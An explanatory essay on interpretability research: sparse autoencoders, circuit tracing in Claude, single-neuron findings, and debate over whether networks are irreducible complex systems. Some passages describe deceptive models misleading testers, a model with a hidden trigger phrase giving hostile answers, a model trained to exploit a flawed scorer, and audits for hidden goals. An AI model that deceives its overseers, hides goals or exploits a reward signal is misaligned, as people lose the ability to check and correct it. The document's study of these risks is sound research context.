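A language model performs many tasks, and its neurons have seemed hard to label. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs with no obvious connection. For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With 1,000 neurons, there would be 499,500 possible pairs. But if "cat" and "chair" are active together, all three neurons fire and "bread"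 appears to be active too, so the scheme works only if few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts the model's activity x, a list of numbers, into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activity from them as x̂. Training minimises:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The formula does not require that a feature mean anything to people or that the original network use it.

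Early results were encouraging and included a feature for "God" in a model with 512 neurons. By 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model reported different features, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. The "God" feature, for example, might respond to any text with a tone of awe. Researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that common summary scores often didn't distinguish real learning from artefacts.

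### Tracing circuits in Claude

In the most detailed attempt on a commercial model, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the output, discarded the weak contributions, and grouped similar features by hand. This produced a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

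One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The diagram also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route.

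In another prompt, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed them in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

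These interventions are much stronger evidence than the diagram, which describes the imitation rather than the original model. The imitation leaves part of the original's activity unexplained. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them. But some of the agreement between the interventions and the diagram is automatic, because the method holds activity up to a chosen layer at values that match the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

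They estimated that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that even the successful diagrams captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal and depends on their own judgement of what was satisfying. It covers only prompts they chose to try, so it does not measure how much of the model they understood.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler tool

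Because a diagram can be persuasive without being useful, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested its sparse autoencoders on a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared them with linear probes at detecting prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples.

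The test included 3,850 prompts of different kinds from the training examples. Some disguised a harmful request with a jailbreak, wording meant to get past a model's refusals. Others looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request to put an alarming sentence into capital letters. Sparse autoencoders seemed likely to have an advantage here, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

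The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity than on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

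Smith and colleagues at DeepMind decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing similar failures elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match the autoencoders even on tasks where they had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. The DeepMind team did find them helpful for spotting such data, because they revealed accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples.

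One task isn't enough to determine whether the features are real. The model may represent harmful intent as a blend of many concepts, in which case no small set of accurate features would capture it. A linear probe also finds only a direction that correlates with harmful prompts, without showing how the model uses it. But a tool that had found the concepts a model reasons with should have a practical advantage over one that hadn't, and few studies have found one.

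### Single neurons reconsidered

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped make the original case for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share.

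This account can be tested on new pictures. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes inhibit it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Cammarata attributes much of what remains hard to interpret in InceptionV1 to its design. When he trained versions with later architectural improvements on the same data, he could interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer, up from almost none. In language models, he attributes most apparent mixing of unrelated features in one neuron to a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone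 who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs had nothing in common.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% remain unexplained. He cautions that these figures depend on how one treats weak activity and on what counts as one thing.

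This 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The definition of "one main meaning" matters far more, and Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition too loose.

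Two studies in November tested similar ideas more systematically. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Jasmine Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. When a neuron in the middle of a language model fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activity, to a running total that later layers read. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

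A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

The other study, Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a written description of a neuron is good enough to predict its behaviour. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because almost any random passage is obviously unrelated to what the neuron responds to. For a neuron that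 responds to Colorado, a passage about Utah would be a harder test.

In a more demanding intervention, they switched a neuron off, then replaced its activity with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only for strong activity. They also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

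The restriction to strong activity matters because weak activity evidently also contributes to the model's performance. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%, which they call modest. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 1.94 would cancel the gain from a fourfold increase in training compute, though the comparison is rough because that law describes other models. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Goodfire was testing its own approach, and outside researchers have yet to repeat the work.

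A good description of when a unit fires may not reveal how it affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will change behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports practical tests in which single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did, much as sparse autoencoders had. But single neurons steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and needed no training.

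If the neuron findings hold up, researchers can study a network's own parts without first training a second network, which may introduce features of its own. The findings also weaken the argument that networks are unintelligible because their concepts are tangled together arbitrarily. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already used neurons to trace circuits and found neurons as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders.

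Descriptions of individual neurons would not explain how the neurons work together. Jonas and Kording knew what every transistor did and still couldn't work out the chip's organisation. A neuron that represents "Colorado" is more informative than a switch, but Nanda's objection still applies. He imagines a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a plan might involve many more than two neurons.

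Other critics were harsher. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure could be right even if 90% of neurons have one main job, because labelling a part is much easier than explaining the computation it belongs to. But there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model is understood, so his figure is best read as a strong opinion.

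### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Some researchers have the ambitious goal of finding the network's true units and explaining how they combine, leaving out nothing important. Smith and colleagues doubt that such units exist. They prefer a pragmatic approach that accepts an imperfect account if it helps with a definite task, such as finding the cause of a strange failure, and they judge the account by whether it does better than simpler methods.

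Cammarata belongs to the ambitious camp. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw, in which each piece limits what the next can be, so understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out only the parts that matter for, say, deception. He also suggests that this might be most of what the field needs, though he labels that idea highly speculative. If he is right, progress should speed up as researchers understand more of the network. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, raising the opposite possibility, that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

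How much of a model someone needs to explain depends on what they want to conclude. A partial method can show that a model has a hidden goal if it happens to find one, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the model has none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and an audit would detect such a goal 25% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. With a 95% detection rate, it would fall to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues think their own method would be very likely to miss safety-relevant computation.

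This favours the ambitious aim for anyone who needs a guarantee, but doesn't make that aim achievable. Finding circuits is intractable in the worst case, and no one has fully explained even a small language model. An advantage of pragmatic work is that its failures show up quickly, as they did at DeepMind. But it may stop at methods like linear probes, which work well today but don't show in advance why they might fail on a new kind of input.

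### From one behaviour to the rest of the network

A successful explanation of one behaviour shows that a network can contain an understandable mechanism. Some of what researchers learn also applies to other behaviours, because networks reuse their parts. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features Claude used for arithmetic problems were also active in different kinds of text that required addition.

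Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their successes are a biased sample. Behaviours with simple mechanisms are presumably easier to explain, so the quarter of prompts that gave satisfying insight may be a poor guide to the other three-quarters. Even a correct explanation may cover only one of several routes to the same answer. The researchers examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to score well on a flawed scoring system, which among other things favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". They found the expected route, through features for the scoring system's biases, but it was weak, and several stronger routes ran directly from recipe features to chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so a successful intervention doesn't show that the explanation is complete.

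A circuit diagram also covers only the parts that are active on the prompts someone has tried. In the insecure-code experiments, one model gave hostile answers only when a request contained a trigger phrase. Someone who traced its circuits on ordinary requests could explain every answer correctly without seeing the mechanism behind the hostile ones. For fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap's second study suggests getting around this by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model to look for what the fine-tuning changed. This doesn't work for a model trained from scratch, because it has no earlier version to compare with.

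## Whether neural networks are intractable because they are complex systems

Some critics think interpretability researchers have explained only scattered behaviours because neural networks are complex systems. In its simplest form, their argument is that nobody can predict or understand complex systems outside narrow regimes, so nobody can predict or understand neural networks outside them either. Few people defend exactly this version. Critics who have published versions of the argument differ on what they treat as the complex system (the training, the finished network, or the network together with its surroundings) and on what they think the complexity prevents.

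### Explaining a finished network

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They doubt that anyone will explain an AI model from its smallest parts, since meteorologists don't trace every molecule of air and few psychologists explain a thought neuron by neuron. They also argue that a model is too large to compress into an explanation a person could grasp. The weights of a leading model take up at least a terabyte, while a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph, or a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If so little text could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter description can keep the main patterns but loses the unusual cases, where they expect many of the risks to be.

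The compression argument shows that no paragraph could replace the model, but an explanation doesn't need to replace it. Nobody can shorten a telephone directory much, yet one sentence explains how to find a number in it. Similarly, much of a language model's terabyte presumably stores facts, and we can explain how the model retrieves them without listing them. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a correct general account might still miss the one request that leads to something harmful.

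Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. Saliency maps, for example, are supposed to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to a network's decision. A 2020 paper reported that the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values, so the maps could not have shown what the network had learned. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding neurons that seemed to handle one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model, but the neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

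This record is a good reason to distrust those methods, but it doesn't show that they failed because of complexity. Jonas and Kording's methods failed on a chip that engineers understand completely. Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote in May 2025, before several studies found single neurons in language models easier to interpret than most researchers had expected.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, goes further and argues that a tractable theory of a large network is impossible, even for a superintelligent AI, because the theory would be a list of billions of weights and the only way to use it would be to run the network. Worden compares this to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know only that it works in those 120 cases.

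This claim is too strong. If the program gives the right answers for a large random sample of pairs from the table, we can be confident that very little of the table is wrong, even without a theory of where it came from. A long list of weights can also have a short theory, as it does for networks that do clock arithmetic. And Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of small collision-avoidance networks for whole ranges of inputs, contrary to Worden's claim that nobody can deduce any general property from a network's weights. But users don't choose their requests at random, so Worden is right that passing a set of tests guarantees nothing about a rare or deliberately chosen request.

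### Understanding the training

Stein and Raidl apply the argument to training, which they think is hard to understand because it is sensitive to the starting weights, involves feedback, and depends on the data and their order.

Their evidence of sensitivity concerns the rule for drawing the starting weights, not the individual values. In a 2015 experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues, a network learned with a new rule but not with an older one, although both rules drew random weights from a bell curve and differed only in its width. But a simple theory that He and colleagues had worked out predicts this sensitivity. In layers of max(0, s) neurons, the older rule shrinks a signal by a factor of √2 per layer, so less than 1/30,000 of it is left after 30 layers. The new rule doubles the variance of the weights, which cancels the shrinkage.

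Stein and Raidl cite a 2017 experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang as evidence of sensitivity to data. An invisible change to a single training image flipped the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl point out that nobody could have foreseen this by looking at the image, but Koh and Liang had found the change with a formula that estimates how each training image affects each answer.

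Feedback is a more serious obstacle, because each weight's update depends on all the other weights. Researchers therefore can't usually work out mathematically how training will go and have to rely on experiments. Stein and Raidl list the usual risks of experiments, such as designs that favour the result the researchers want and results that others can't reproduce.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would change how networks learn. But researchers may be able to understand a property's effects without removing it. Physicists can explain gas pressure, for example, even though the molecules never stop colliding. Stein and Raidl allow for this when they suggest looking for the right level of coarse-graining. They leave open whether an explanation that holds for one set of training data will hold for another, because they know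 of no study that has tested this.

Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from experiments with a simplified substitute for a neural network, a grid of cells that each followed one of two cellular automaton rules, 4 or 146. He trained the grid to produce a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps, switching the rule of one random cell at a time and keeping any change that didn't make the result worse. The training succeeded, but most of the solutions looked complicated and had no recognisable mechanism. A person can build a simple solution by placing a single rule 146 cell in the right position, but the training usually didn't find it.

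Wolfram infers that machine learning picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building mechanisms. He therefore expects no general explanation of how a trained system works, only "pockets" where a simpler account holds. He also thinks that forcing a system to be understandable would deprive it of the most powerful computations.

The experiments show that training can produce a messy solution when a neat one exists. They are weaker evidence that the messy solutions are irreducible, which Wolfram expects but doesn't prove. Networks that multiply also looked messy until Huu Danh Nguyen ordered the numbers by their logarithms. The goal of surviving for exactly 50 steps is arbitrary and has no structure for a solution to reflect, whereas arithmetic and language have a lot. Wolfram did train similar grids on examples of a simple function, and they looked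 just as tangled, but nobody seems to have studied them as closely as the networks that add.

### From exact behaviour to useful questions

Peter Park's essay *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) is about an advanced AI system together with its environment. Park borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from ecologists, who generally can't foresee how an invasive species will affect the community it enters. Park expects a highly capable AI in a new setting to be similarly unpredictable, so that the quickest way to learn what it will do is to run it there. Park cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons up, and thinks it failed because the brain is irreducible.

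Those who replied to Park mostly accepted that nobody can predict such a system's exact actions without running it. But one commenter, Erik, pointed out that someone who knows roughly how the game-playing program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win at chess, though not which moves it will make. Researchers might similarly discover that a model checks whether it is being tested, without being able to predict the rest of its behaviour. Another commenter, Beth, observed that anyone who knows people's goals and habits can predict them in many useful ways. Park agreed, but doubted that researchers could read goals from a network's internal data in a way guaranteed to hold in an unfamiliar environment.

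Another commenter noticed that this reply changes the claim, because predictions can be likely to hold without being guaranteed. They also objected that "irreducible" turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. Predictions about new conditions are often poor in ecology and good in chemistry, and it is not yet clear which field the study of neural networks will resemble.

Similar shifts occur in the other versions of the argument:

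| Version | What the evidence supports | What the author concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Tracing every small part is a poor way to forecast a large system | Researchers probably won't find a network's mechanisms |
| Stein and Raidl | Nobody can solve for the exact path of the weights | Some general features of training may stay opaque |
| Park | Exact actions in a new setting are unpredictable without a trial | A network's internal data won't give reliable warning of danger |
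| Worden | No set of tests gives certainty about every input | Tests reveal nothing about untested inputs |

The shift from prediction to mechanism is especially clear in the comparison with weather. Meteorologists ignore individual molecules, but they understand how storms work very well because pressure, temperature and wind obey known equations. The example supports looking for the right large-scale variables, and gives no reason to think that a network's mechanisms can't be discovered.

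In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) applies limits from chaos theory and mathematical proof to AI agents. Ganguly argues that no agent can work out, for every environment, how far ahead its own predictions are reliable, and suggests that the errors that build up in long chains of reasoning reflect the same kind of limit. Ganguly calls the link to language models "illustrative rather than empirical". This caution is justified because a model that checks its work may correct an error before it grows.

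### Whether complex systems share their limits

Even with a fixed meaning of "unpredictable", the argument works only if complex systems share the same limits. James Ladyman and Karoline Wiesner have proposed conditions for complexity that include many interacting parts, no central control, feedback and an exchange with the outside world. A network in training arguably meets them all. It has many neurons, each weight changes according to the signals through its own connection, earlier changes affect later ones, and the data come from outside. A trained network fits less well because its weights no longer change, although a language model still has feedback in that it takes its own earlier words as input.

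A beehive meets the same conditions, so meeting them is weak evidence about how predictable something is. Baker (2024), in *On Complexity Science*, complains that a leading textbook's definition seems to cover any system that changes over time. Baker found the field coherent only after hearing a narrower definition from David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Krakauer defines complex systems as adaptive ones. He says that studying them means theorising about things that themselves theorise, and asks how hard physics would be if particles could think.

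On Krakauer's definition, economies and brains are complex systems, and neural networks probably are too, but the atmosphere and earthquake faults are not. In that case, we couldn't use the records of weather and earthquake forecasting to learn about the limits of complex systems. A looser definition includes them all, but then it is hard to say what they share. One participant in the discussion of Baker's post suggested that the common feature might be difficulty, and noted that thinking doesn't always make a system difficult. For example, an employee whose salary stops will almost certainly quit, while it can be hard to predict whether eddies will form when two fluids meet.

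The causes of difficulty differ as well. Chaos limits weather forecasts, seismologists can't measure the stress inside a fault, and the Dutch registers didn't record whether people wanted children. A network might face any of these obstacles or none, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it is complex. *Unifying complexity science and machine learning* (Krakauer, 2023) treats machine learning as a way to predict complex phenomena in fine detail, which complements the coarser understanding that complexity science offers.

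### How networks differ from brains and ecosystems

Researchers have complete access to neural networks, as Simon and colleagues emphasise, but not to natural systems. Beren, a commenter on Park's essay who had worked in neuroscience, described the practical difference. A neuroscientist may train mice for months, insert probes and get noisy readings from a small fraction of the cells. An interpretability researcher can load a model, make one precise change, measure any quantity and try again. The researcher can also experiment on identical copies of the model, whereas no two mice have the same brain or past.

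Park had anticipated this reply and expected that easier access would speed up the work only moderately, because it wouldn't make an irreducible system reducible. Beren answered that the Human Brain Project might have failed because of poor management and unrealistic goals. One failed project isn't enough evidence to tell which of them is right.

The controlled experiments with insecure code showed that access matters for some questions, but access was not enough for Jonas and Kording to understand a chip. Most outsiders lack this access to commercial models, because companies usually keep the weights and training data secret. An outside auditor may be unable to examine such a model's internals directly, just as seismologists cannot directly examine a fault ten kilometres underground.

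### What may make networks harder

In some respects a large network may be harder to understand than a natural system. A litre of air consists of vast numbers of molecules of a few kinds, so a few averages describe it well. A language model's weights reflect what people have written about law, cookery and many other subjects, and averaging them would discard most of the information they contain. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet found a simple description of the structure of such data, and challenge readers to write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using only pixel values. There is some reason to hope for a simple description, because images, sounds and texts share certain statistical patterns. For example, word frequencies follow the same type of law in many languages, though such a law falls far short of explaining what the words mean.

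The range of inputs is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but people constantly write sensible prompts that nobody has written before. No known law connects a model's answers to familiar prompts with its answers to unfamiliar ones, whereas air and water obey the same physical laws in a record-breaking storm as in an ordinary one.

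Predicting a model's behavior differs from forecasting the weather because some users deliberately look for prompts that make the model misbehave. Harm may also arise from how a model and its surroundings affect each other, and one of Park's defenders argued that inspecting the model alone could not reveal such harm. Erik and Beren had in mind narrower questions, such as whether a model is deceiving its developers, where the answer is more likely to lie inside the model.

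Companies also replace their models quickly, and may retire one within a year or two of its release. An analysis that takes months, like the one of Chinchilla, may be out of date soon after it is finished. Meteorologists, by contrast, have built up decades of experience because the laws governing the atmosphere don't change. Some findings about neural networks may carry over to new models, since networks of different designs seem to learn similar representations. AI agents can also now do part of the work of describing neurons.

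### Amodei's case for looking inside

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of the critics' description. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he quotes Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are grown more than they are built, and compares them to plants, whose exact shape nobody can predict. But he concludes that this unpredictability is why researchers must look inside models.

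Amodei's main worry is deception. A deceptive model would also try to mislead its testers, so he compares relying on its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as lying or seeking power. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

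As evidence of progress, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and others tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but those teams might have succeeded without the tools, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. The interpretability results published so far fall well short of a reliable way to check models for flaws. Amodei also has a commercial interest in interpretability, which he hopes will give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors.

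Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active without tracing any thought neuron by neuron, so the comparison favours their approach. They have a point, but it also narrows the disagreement. A check-up has to detect only a few broad properties, so it may be possible even if a model's exact behaviour is irreducible.

### What each side recommends

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and more on representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that go with a property such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. The recommendation hardly depends on the argument from complexity, because a method that works better than others is worth using even on a network whose mechanisms researchers could discover. DeepMind's linear probes, which also read patterns across many neurons,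 beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. But if short descriptions lose the unusual cases, a description in terms of a few broad patterns will too, so the compression argument also counts against top-down methods such as representation engineering.

Park prefers simple precautions, such as limiting what an AI system can do and testing it in something like the high-security laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Limiting a system's actions makes sense whenever people are unsure what it will do, whatever the reason. Testing fits less well with the argument, because if only a trial in the exact environment can show how a model will behave there, good behaviour in a laboratory is weak evidence of how it will behave outside. Erik added that to test for a planned betrayal, researchers would have to fool the model into believing it had a real opportunity.

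Of the recommendations, Worden's relies most on the argument. Since nobody can understand the network, Worden would enclose it in a guardrail, a separate system that blocks harmful actions and has properties engineers can prove. The guardrail would need a model of the world to forecast each action's effects, including those on people and society. But society is a standard example of a complex system. If complexity rules out a tractable theory of a network, it should rule out one of society too, and then nobody could prove the guardrail safe. The idea is more plausible for a factory robot, where the possible harms are mostly physical and engineers can list many of them.

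Stein and Raidl suggest that if the opacity of ordinary training is irreducible, the remedy may be to build models that are interpretable from the start. If Wolfram's trade-off is real, such models would be less capable, so companies would have little reason to adopt them. Amodei's proposals include more research, public disclosure of companies' safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China to gain time. These proposals depend on interpretability being able to succeed within a decade or so, which it cannot do if the strong versions of the argument are correct.

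Simon and colleagues want a deeper theory of training, partly because governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. Their programme requires large-scale variables that a theory can predict, such as the loss and the sharpness. Wolfram accepts that large systems have smooth training curves, but compares such regularities to brain waves, which may reveal little about how a brain processes information. To be useful for safety, the theory would have to predict variables closer to a model's behaviour, such as how often it deceives people, and so far it has not.
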